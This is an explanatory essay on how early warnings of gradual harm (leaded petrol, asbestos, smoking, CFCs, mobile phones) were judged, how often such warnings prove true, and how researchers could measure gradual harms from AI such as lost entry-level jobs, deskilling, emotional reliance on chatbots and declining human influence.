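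The *Late lessons* volumes do not measure the effect of each condition, but the 2013 volume lists the main barriers, including short political and financial horizons, unfamiliar technologies, cautious science, powerful interests and institutions that favour the status quo. In the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* argue that the evidence needed for action should depend on the possible harm, the claimed benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. That fits the quick bans on CFC sprays and thalidomide, where people lost little by giving up the product.

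The European Environment Agency's account of CFCs is less convincing. It describes "regulatory neglect" between the warning of 1974 and firm evidence of ozone loss. That fits most of Europe fairly well, but the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 on the basis of a prediction. The editors argue more convincingly that because CFCs were new, long-lived and spread through the whole atmosphere, anyone could have foreseen that any problem would take many years to go away.

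None of this shows how much each condition mattered. With nine conditions and only four main cases, many explanations fit equally well. Some conditions also occurred together. CFCs had good measurements, few producers, affordable substitutes and victims everywhere, and no fifth product had all but one of these, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. The four products were also chosen because they turned out to be harmful, which leaves out every suspected product that proved safe.

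### Questions to ask about a new technology

The cases do suggest what to check while a product is still spreading. Some questions concern how soon anyone could prove harm:

- Is someone recording who uses the product and how much, and did the records begin before nearly everyone used it?
- Would the harm be unusual, or would it only add to a common problem that has many other causes?
- How long would the harm take to appear, and will the product have changed by then?
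- Can researchers whom the makers do not control get the data and publish what they find?

Others concern how soon anyone could control it:

- Who has to produce the evidence, the seller or the critics?
- Could users switch to something else at a reasonable cost, and would the companies able to supply it want to?
- Are the people who would be harmed as well organized as those who would lose from controls?
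- If sales stopped tomorrow, how long would exposure continue?

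## Does hindsight make the early warnings look better than they were?

Leaded petrol, asbestos, cigarettes and CFCs make early warnings look reliable partly because historians chose these cases after scientists had proved the harm. This is selection bias, since the sample contains only warnings that came true. People have warned that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, that the sweetener saccharin causes bladder cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Each warning had a published study behind it, but later research supported none of them.

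A second problem is hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how easy it was to predict. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. A second group read the same evidence but also learned that a flood had happened, and most of them judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

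Yandell Henderson benefits from both biases. His prediction that leaded petrol would poison people slowly is famous, but few people remember that he first warned of mania on Fifth Avenue or that his estimate of the lead in street air was probably far too high. An official in 1925 could not have known which of his statements to trust.

The objection about hindsight applies mainly to the period before proof, when officials had to decide what to do about a warning that might be wrong. Merewether had counted the cases of asbestosis by 1930, and the Surgeon General's committee had reported on smoking by 1964. Nobody needed foresight to act after that, and much of the damage from asbestos and tobacco came later.

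### The critics of precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should sometimes act against a danger before anyone has proved it. Under the weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to sell a product or start an activity, as Henderson wanted for leaded petrol.

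The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle but rejects the strong one. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. One of his examples, in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), is a proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved anywhere from six lives to more than a hundred. But regulation also makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. On the most pessimistic estimate, every $7 million of cost leads to one death, so the new limit could have caused almost 30 deaths a year. Sunstein acknowledges that researchers dispute such estimates. Still, if even a small chance of serious harm is enough to forbid something, the strong form forbids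 both the new limit and the old one.

The American rule that kept thalidomide off the market also makes patients wait longer for drugs that would help them. Sunstein thinks people overlook this kind of harm partly because they judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples of it. Most people can easily recall asbestos and tobacco, but hardly anyone can name a useful product that a mistaken warning kept off the market.

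In *But is it true?* (1995), Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, reviewed the evidence for a series of environmental alarms, including those about saccharin, acid rain and the pesticide DDT. He thought most were unfounded or exaggerated, and called his chapter on asbestos and Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, "No runs, no hits, all errors". He made an exception for the ozone layer.

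In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky distinguish two ways to make a society safer. Anticipation means preventing a harm, which requires knowing what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to stop it without causing something worse. Resilience means building up wealth, knowledge and organization that people can use against whatever goes wrong. They prefer resilience because people can rarely predict well enough for anticipation to work, and because richer societies are healthier.

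Resilience works well when people notice a mistake soon and can undo it. Thalidomide nearly fit this description, since doctors could see the injuries within months of exposure and stop prescribing the drug. Resilience works badly for a disease that appears forty years after exposure, or for a gas that stays in the air for a century. Britain was rich and had good hospitals when its mesothelioma deaths peaked, but neither its wealth nor its hospitals could help people who had already breathed in asbestos fibres.

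### How often is a warning right?

Even a fairly good warning system produces mostly false alarms if serious harm is rare. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 new products are seriously harmful, and critics warn about 80 per cent of the harmful products and 20 per cent of the others. They raise 40 correct warnings and 190 false alarms.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
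| Not seriously harmful | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 products with a warning, only 40, or about 17 per cent, are harmful. The critics are four times as likely to warn about a harmful product as about a safe one, but there are 19 times as many safe products, so most of their warnings are false.

The example also shows when acting on warnings is worth the cost. If restricting a product costs $1 million, restricting all 230 costs $230 million and prevents 40 harms. Each harm would have to cost at least $5.75 million to justify this, or about six times as much as restricting one product. If the restrictions prevent only half of the harm, the threshold doubles to $11.5 million.

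The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If critics warned about only 5 per cent of safe products, 46 per cent of warnings would be right, and the harm would have to cost about twice as much as the precaution for acting on a warning to be worthwhile. If they warned about half of safe products, fewer than 8 per cent of warnings would be right, and the harm would have to cost 13 times as much.

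Nobody knows the true rate of false alarms, and specialists disagree even about their own fields. Paolo Boffetta and colleagues argued in 2008 that studies of the causes of cancer are especially prone to them. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* replies that Boffetta's group gave few examples and ignored the real dangers that such studies can miss.

Warnings in one real set were right much more often than those in the invented one. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took an earlier researcher's list of 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971 and judged the warnings using about thirty years of later evidence. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he found 18 valid (58 per cent) and 13 mistaken. At that rate, precaution is worthwhile if the harm would cost at least about 1.7 times as much as the precaution. But the list included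 only warnings that had grown into public controversies, which probably left out many weak ones.

Mazur also looked for signs that could have separated the true warnings from the false ones at the time. True warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from a government agent or a campaign group. They also tended to appear when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity did not help to tell true warnings from false ones. Doll and Hill's warning about smoking and Molina and Rowland's about CFCs would have looked more credible by these signs, but Lucy Deane's about asbestos would have looked less credible because she was a government inspector.

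The four products also differed in how much a precaution would have cost. Other propellants were cheaper than CFCs, so replacing CFCs in spray cans made sense even if the warning had only a small chance of being right. Giving up asbestos in every ship and power station in 1906 on the word of Murray's one patient would have been much harder to justify, though checking the patient's story would have cost almost nothing.

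### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often governments had regulated something harmless. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 alleged cases. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation, including Wildavsky's.

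They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had taken regulatory action against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. They relied on international scientific reviews where they could, then on national ones, and on individual papers where there were no reviews.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
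| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and American regulators' long reluctance to allow food irradiation. Only saccharin and irradiation involved restricting a product. American regulators required a warning label on saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists later found that the mechanism probably doesn't operate in people.

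Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is "misplaced". Their review does discredit many of the critics' examples, and anyone who counted the ozone layer, global warming and second-hand smoke as false alarms had poor judgment about which warnings were false. But the review does not show that warnings are usually right, because it leaves out alarms that governments ignored, such as the one about coffee. These are the mistaken warnings that Wildavsky had in mind.

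The 32 undecided cases matter even more. It is very hard to show that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If governments had acted in all 32 cases and half of those risks eventually proved imaginary, there would be 20 false positives and 44 real risks, instead of 4 and 28.

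Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of the review for calling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Regulators often assume the worst about a chemical as a precaution, for example, and Cox objected that the reviewers had treated such assumptions as facts. Some of the verdicts do look doubtful. The 28 "real" risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators consider safe in normal amounts. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and published the whole list so others could check it. Hansen was also on the editorial team of the 2013 volume, which recommends more precaution.

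False positives are also harder to discover than false negatives. If a harmful product stays on sale, its victims eventually appear in hospital and death records. But when a government bans a harmless product, people stop using it and researchers have little reason to keep studying it. A count of known mistakes therefore tends to make precaution look better than it is.

Acting on a warning that turns out to be false can still be a sensible decision. In early 1976 a new flu virus, similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, infected soldiers at an American army base. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss that large, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 per cent. Experts thought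 the chance was much higher.

The pandemic never came. Officials suspended the campaign after vaccinating about 40 million people because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was appearing several times more often in vaccinated people than in others. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea, although some members thought distribution would then take too long. Storing the vaccine would have kept most of the protection and, if the outbreak failed to spread, avoided most of the harm. Two small studies available before the campaign began suggested that the outbreak was more likely to die out than to spread.

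### The warnings about mobile phones

The European Environment Agency itself warned in 2007, 2009 and 2011 that radiation from mobile phones might cause cancers of the head. It advised governments and the public to reduce exposure, especially for children, through measures such as texting and using headsets. These warnings are a fairer test of its judgement than the cases of asbestos or lead, because it made them before the outcome was known.

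The evidence on mobile phones and brain tumours was mixed at the time. Hansen and Tickner report that most scientific reviews found no danger from less than ten years of use. A few studies found slightly more tumours among people who had used phones for longer, on the side of the head where they held the phone. But these studies relied on patients' memories of their phone use, and patients who know where their tumour is may overestimate how often they held the phone on that side. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed the radiation from phones as "possibly" carcinogenic. Lennart Hardell, a Swedish cancer specialist whose own studies had found some of the highest risks, co-wrote the European Environment Agency's 2013 chapter on phones.

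Later evidence has mostly gone against the warning. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization covered 63 studies of people and found that mobile phone users were 1.01 times as likely as non-users to develop glioma, the most common kind of brain cancer, with a margin of error from 0.89 to 1.13. The risk did not rise with years of use or hours of calls. Another study published that year avoided the problem of memory by following more than 250,000 Europeans over time, as Doll and Hill had followed British doctors, and found no link between hours of calls and brain tumours.

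The main evidence on the other side comes from animals. A companion review in 2025 concluded with high certainty that this kind of radiation causes gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. But in the largest of those experiments, the rats received whole-body radiation for nine hours a day, and the exposed males lived longer than the unexposed ones. Saccharin also caused cancer in male rats but apparently not in people.

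Brain cancer rates have stayed roughly level in countries where almost everyone has used a mobile phone for more than twenty years. Lung cancer deaths in England and Wales, by contrast, rose fifteenfold in the 25 years after 1922. The warning about phones was probably a false alarm, although a very small risk, or one that takes forty years to appear, could still exist. Users could follow the warning with little trouble by texting or using a headset. Its other effects are harder to measure, and include needless worry and perhaps less trust in the next warning.

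Some of the agency's other warnings have held up better. In the 2013 volume, it also raised concerns about insecticides that harm bees and about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and can linings. The European Union banned the outdoor use of three of the insecticides in 2018. Its food safety authority cut the safe daily intake of bisphenol A about 20,000-fold in 2023, although Germany's risk assessment institute disagreed with the new figure. These decisions are weaker evidence than proof of harm, since regulators can be mistaken too.

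### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling new technology. Early on, people can change a technology easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1922 General Motors could have given up tetraethyl lead and lost only some research and a patent. By 1970 refineries and a whole nation's cars depended on it.

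Acting on every warning would mean responding to many false alarms, but by the time there is proof, a technology is hard to change. This dilemma may be getting worse. According to PreventionWeb's summary of the 2013 *Late lessons* volume, people now adopt technologies faster and across more of the world, which leaves less time to learn about them while they are still easy to change.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies that people can easily correct if they turn out to be harmful, and to watch for signs of trouble. Sunstein suggests a compatible approach for the weak precautionary principle, matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal limits. How strong the evidence should be for each step is a matter of judgement, and people now dispute it over AI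 as well.

Research is worth funding because a second test removes many false alarms. Suppose researchers study all 230 products with warnings in the invented example, and their studies are as accurate as the original warnings but make independent mistakes. The studies would flag 80 per cent of the 40 harmful products (32) and 20 per cent of the 190 others (38). The share of flagged products that are harmful would rise from 17 to 46 per cent, but the studies would also wrongly clear 8 harmful products. *A precautionary public health protection strategy*, which concerns power lines and childhood leukaemia, compares early studies of a hazard to medical screening tests, which also produce many false positives and need confirming with further tests.

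While the research continues, a cheap and reversible step can limit the damage. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal, and no known substitute did everything they did. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within about a year nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the chemicals. If the concern had proved wrong, producers could have gone back to the old recipe.

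The weakness of this approach is that a company or government can promise research to put off a decision. Hansen and Tickner therefore say that research should accompany other measures, not replace them. It also helps to settle in advance who will pay, when the results are due and what finding would lead to a ban. Kehoe's promise to withdraw leaded petrol if anyone proved it dangerous specified none of these.

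In 1926 a committee came close to the middle course when it recommended further publicly funded studies of leaded petrol, but the government allowed the sales and never paid for the studies. It could have tested the air in a few busy streets every year and followed the same garage workers for decades. Cities that had banned the fuel could have kept their bans for a while so that researchers could compare them with cities that allowed it. The methods of the 1920s would probably have missed a loss of a few IQ points in children, but they might have shown lead building up along the roads as traffic grew, forty years before Patterson's article.

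## Which gradual harms from AI could be measured and traced to their cause?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and computer code on request, in November 2022. Four years later, more than a billion people use AI. Critics warn that it could slowly eliminate the jobs in which beginners learn a trade, weaken the skills of people who rely on it, make lonely people lonelier, or leave humans with less say over companies and governments. Some of these warnings may be wrong. To test them, researchers need a plausible explanation of how AI would cause the harm, measurements from before AI spread to compare with later ones, and a way to tell whether AI caused any change.

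### Fewer jobs for beginners

Junior office workers often do routine work that follows written instructions, which is also the kind of work AI does best. Experienced workers rely more on what they have learned from practice. A company that adopts AI might therefore hire fewer beginners without laying anyone off, which would make the change easy to miss.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for this in the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by "exposure", meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or do, and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per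 cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there would have been 110 at the end if those jobs had kept pace. There were 89, so the shortfall is:

(110 − 89) ÷ 110 ≈ 19%

Total employment among young workers fell by only about 2 per cent, not 19, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a care worker lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in less exposed ones, so the gap between the two may overstate how many jobs disappeared.

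Several details fit the idea that AI is responsible. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Companies hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, and it was sharpest in the states that used AI most.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the decline. The most exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and by mid-2020 their employment of young people had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. That gain was gone by late 2022, and the relative employment of young people then fell another 17 points. The end of the boom explains the loss of the earlier gain but not the further fall.

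The effects of education are harder to separate from those of AI. Jobs exposed to AI usually require a degree, and the job market for graduates may have worsened for other reasons. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the estimated decline from 18 to 9 points. But AI may threaten graduate jobs because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured.

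In ADP's payroll data, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 13 points behind their employment in the least exposed jobs between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey it fell only 2 points behind, and the margin of error includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. The decline is therefore probably real in offices, but the 19 per cent figure should not be applied to the whole economy.

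#### The rival explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that researchers have mistaken the effects of working from home for the effects of AI. Managers find it harder to supervise and train a beginner they rarely meet, so companies that went remote may have come to prefer experienced people. The jobs that people can do from home are also mostly the jobs exposed to AI. Rankings of occupations by these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order.

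Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that, relative to carpenters, who rarely work from home, about one in twenty financial analyst hires had shifted from junior to senior by 2025.

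A calculation like this can separate the two causes only by using occupations that are more affected by one than the other. Bank tellers and receptionists are exposed to AI but cannot easily work from home, while family therapists can work from home but are less exposed to AI. Such occupations are a minority because AI exposure and the ability to work from home have a correlation of 0.77, so the result can depend on which data are used. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted their payroll figures for remote work, the decline shrank only from 18 to 15 points. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler relied on online CVs and job advertisements.

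The timing gives some support to each side. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and levelled off afterwards. AI cannot have caused that rise. But the gap in the payroll data was still widening in mid-2026, and continued improvement in AI explains this better than the move to remote work, which mostly happened in 2020. According to Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026), economists at the New York Federal Reserve think remote work has "meaningfully contributed" to young graduates' difficulties so far and that AI may matter more from now on.

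The gene that Fisher proposed to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer would have had to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. A much weaker confounder could explain a shortfall of 19 per cent, and remote work could plausibly account for a good part of it.

Grouping people by their degree instead of their job avoids one of these problems, because a computing graduate who becomes a care worker still counts as a computing graduate. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to be employed at first. They also earned 13 per cent less, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The payroll result is therefore less likely to come only from people changing occupation, but remote work could still be a confounder.

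#### 1.5 million missing jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a report published in November 2026, uses a simpler baseline. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. The report finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report describes the missing workers as "not being hired in the first place".

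The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the estimate would fall by about three-quarters. The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap, so AI is only a possible cause. Yet the Burning Glass Institute states as fact in the report's subtitle that AI is narrowing "the first rung of office careers".

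The report's figures on job advertisements relate more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. That comparison does not depend on a trend from 2005, though the industries that use AI widely are probably also the ones where people work from home.

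### Lost skill

People get worse at things they stop practising, and they may pay less attention when they expect a machine to catch what they miss. Measuring these effects is difficult because it requires finding a job in which someone has recorded how well people work without help.

Colonoscopy is one of the few areas where a gradual harm from AI could be measured and traced to its cause. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals have long recorded the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. AI can mark anything suspicious on the video with a box. Four centres in Poland introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared the examinations that doctors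 did without AI in the three months before and after the system was introduced.

| Examinations | Patients | With an adenoma found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent is unlikely to be chance, since the margin of error puts it between 1.6 and 10.5 points. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months and never received the system. The centres did 795 examinations in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. The patients may also have differed.

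The last row of the table is another reason for caution. Randomized trials have usually found that AI helps doctors find more adenomas, yet these doctors found fewer with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Either something unrelated to AI lowered detection for everyone, or the doctors had become so much less attentive that the AI could not make up for it.

Three months is a short time for an expert to lose a skill. It seems more likely that the doctors picked up a habit, such as waiting for the box to appear, which they might drop just as quickly. A better replication would introduce the system at many centres in random order and compare unaided examinations at centres that have it with those at centres still waiting for it. It would also need to run for years and check whether detection recovers when doctors spend a month without AI.

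Experiments with learners give clearer results because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their notes and books. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students who had received hints did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

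Adults show a similar effect. In an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use AI averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who could not.

These experiments show that AI can cause people to learn less over hours or weeks. They don't show that people lose skills they already have, or how far behind a student would be after ten years. People can also disagree about when a lost skill counts as a harm. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. Losing a skill matters more for a doctor or programmer who needs it to notice when the AI is wrong.

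### Emotional reliance on chatbots

A chatbot is always available and rarely sounds impatient. Talking to one could comfort a lonely person, or it could deepen their loneliness by taking up time and effort that would otherwise go into friendships.

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, the news site 404 Media reported in November 2026. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93 per cent of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI had not entirely replaced human friends for most of them.

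The survey asked each person once, which is not enough to tell whether loneliness or AI came first. Suppose that it had covered 1,000 people and found this (the numbers are invented):

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI as a friend | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Do not | 100 | 600 | 14% |

AI might have no effect on loneliness. If 200 of the 1,000 people were already lonely, and half of them turned to AI compared with a quarter of the others, the survey would produce this table. But AI might also be harmful. The table would be the same if one person in seven was lonely in both groups at first, so that about 43 of the 300 users would have been lonely anyway, and AI made another 57 lonely. A confounder could also produce it. For example, moving to a new city could make people lonely and leave them with more time for chatbots.

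In a 2025 trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. These differences had small and mixed effects. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

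The best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But people chose how long to talk instead of being assigned an amount at random, so this finding has much the same weakness as a survey. The researchers did allow for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest form of the problem, that people who were already lonelier used the chatbot more. They could not rule out that some people's lives got worse during the month and that they turned to the chatbot as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

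Shorter experiments have found a benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that people felt less lonely after a short conversation with an AI companion than after watching online videos. Both results could be true, since a companion might make someone less lonely right after a conversation but lonelier after long, regular use.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether companion chatbots affect loneliness by paying randomly chosen regular users to stop using them for four weeks. Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran a similar trial in 2018, when they paid about a third of a group of Facebook users, chosen at random, to leave the site for four weeks. Those who left reported slightly higher well-being. Loneliness questionnaires are decades older than chatbots, so a baseline exists. But a four-week trial would be too short to detect a harm that takes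 years, and as with lead and IQ, no individual could know whether the product had caused their loneliness.

### Declining human influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower and much larger harm in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people tolerably well partly because they need them, and that AI could remove the need:

1. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass things on.
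2. As AI becomes cheaper or better in these roles, competition pushes each organization to use it, including those whose leaders would prefer not to.
3. An institution that depends less on people has less reason to respond to them. A strike has little force if AI can do the work.
4. The losses reinforce each other. Companies that earn more with fewer workers can spend the money on influencing laws and opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

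Nothing in this argument requires an AI system to disobey anyone or seize power. Each decision to use AI could be reasonable and legal.

In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk, gradual harm ends more abruptly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, summarizes it as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Chin compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out almost $1 trillion of American share values, which mostly recovered within half an hour. The crash took minutes but followed a move to automated trading that had taken years. It illustrates fairly well how a system can become fragile unnoticed, but because the market recovered so quickly, it is little evidence of whether a whole society could fail in this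 way.

One objection to both arguments is that people would still own the AI systems and elect the governments. If AI does what its owners want, the owners can tell it to stop. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even if each system did what its owner wanted, competition between the owners could still lead to a result none of them wanted. Most people also own very little. The disagreement is about whether votes and property rights would still give people control once those people were no longer needed for anything.

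Historical evidence on this is limited. Machines replaced most farm workers in rich countries, and many of those countries extended the vote over the same period. But the farm workers found other jobs in which employers needed them, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a time when there are no such jobs. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are a closer comparison. They are less often democratic, though political scientists dispute how much of that is due to oil.

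The economy is still far from the situation that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses from AI up to June 2026, and experienced workers in exposed occupations had mostly kept their jobs. These findings only show how far the process has gone, so they can't be used to predict whether the economy will reach that situation.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators to watch, including AI's share of national income, as distinct from the shares of human labour and capital, and the part that people still play in major company decisions. Statisticians have long measured a related figure, the share of national income that goes to workers. But in the United States that share began falling around 2000, and economists have blamed globalization, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies, so a further fall would not by itself show that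 AI was the cause.

Political influence is even harder to measure. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared opinion polls with what happened to 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. Average citizens seemed to have almost no influence of their own once the study accounted for the preferences of rich people and organized interest groups. Critics replied that rich and average Americans agree about most policies, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government followed. Researchers therefore had no agreed baseline for political influence even before AI arrived.

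Even with such a baseline, it would be hard to attribute harms to AI. Researchers can't randomly assign governments to go without AI, and countries that use less of it will differ in many other ways. The closest thing to a signature effect would be a state that keeps its revenue and its army while most of its citizens have no paid work, but by the time anyone saw that, it would be late to act.

### What makes AI easier and harder to study

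AI companies record chatbot conversations as they happen, so they can measure a user's exposure far more precisely than Doll and Hill could measure smoking. The records also show what a chatbot told a particular person. But outsiders mostly depend on what the companies choose to release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could tell in which occupations people hand tasks over to AI because Anthropic publishes summaries of how people use Claude.

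Even with the records, it is unclear what counts as a dose. An hour of fixing spreadsheets with a chatbot is a different exposure from an hour of confiding in it. Measures of exposure by occupation are even cruder, because they record what AI could do in a job, not whether anyone used it. Lambert and Schindler point to a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that linked surveys of actual use to official records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

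**Staggered adoption** can take the place of an experiment. Facebook opened to American universities one after another from 2004. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared universities that already had it with those that did not yet have it, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. ChatGPT became available in most of the world on a single day, which makes a similar comparison harder. Italy blocked it for about a month in 2023, but that is much too short to reveal a gradual harm.

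Employers, schools and hospitals still introduce AI at different times. Early adopters may be richer or already short of staff, so comparing them with later ones can mislead. An organization that plans to introduce AI everywhere could remove this problem at almost no cost by choosing the order at random.

**Unexposed groups** are disappearing. People who avoid AI are increasingly unusual in other ways, and AI may affect them anyway. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on measuring cumulative harm, gives the example of software that ranks job applicants. An applicant can see an outright rejection, but when the software always ranks certain people slightly lower, the harm is spread across thousands of applications, and nobody can identify which applicants would otherwise have been hired. Applicants are exposed to this software even if they have never opened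 a chatbot.

Contamination of this kind ruined Kehoe's comparisons, and it also weakens randomized trials. Suppose chatbot use lowers a test score by 5 points, and researchers ask half their volunteers to avoid chatbots. If 40 per cent of that group use them anyway, that group's average score falls by 2 points, and the trial measures a difference of 3 points instead of 5. Detecting the smaller difference takes almost three times as many volunteers (5² ÷ 3² ≈ 2.8).

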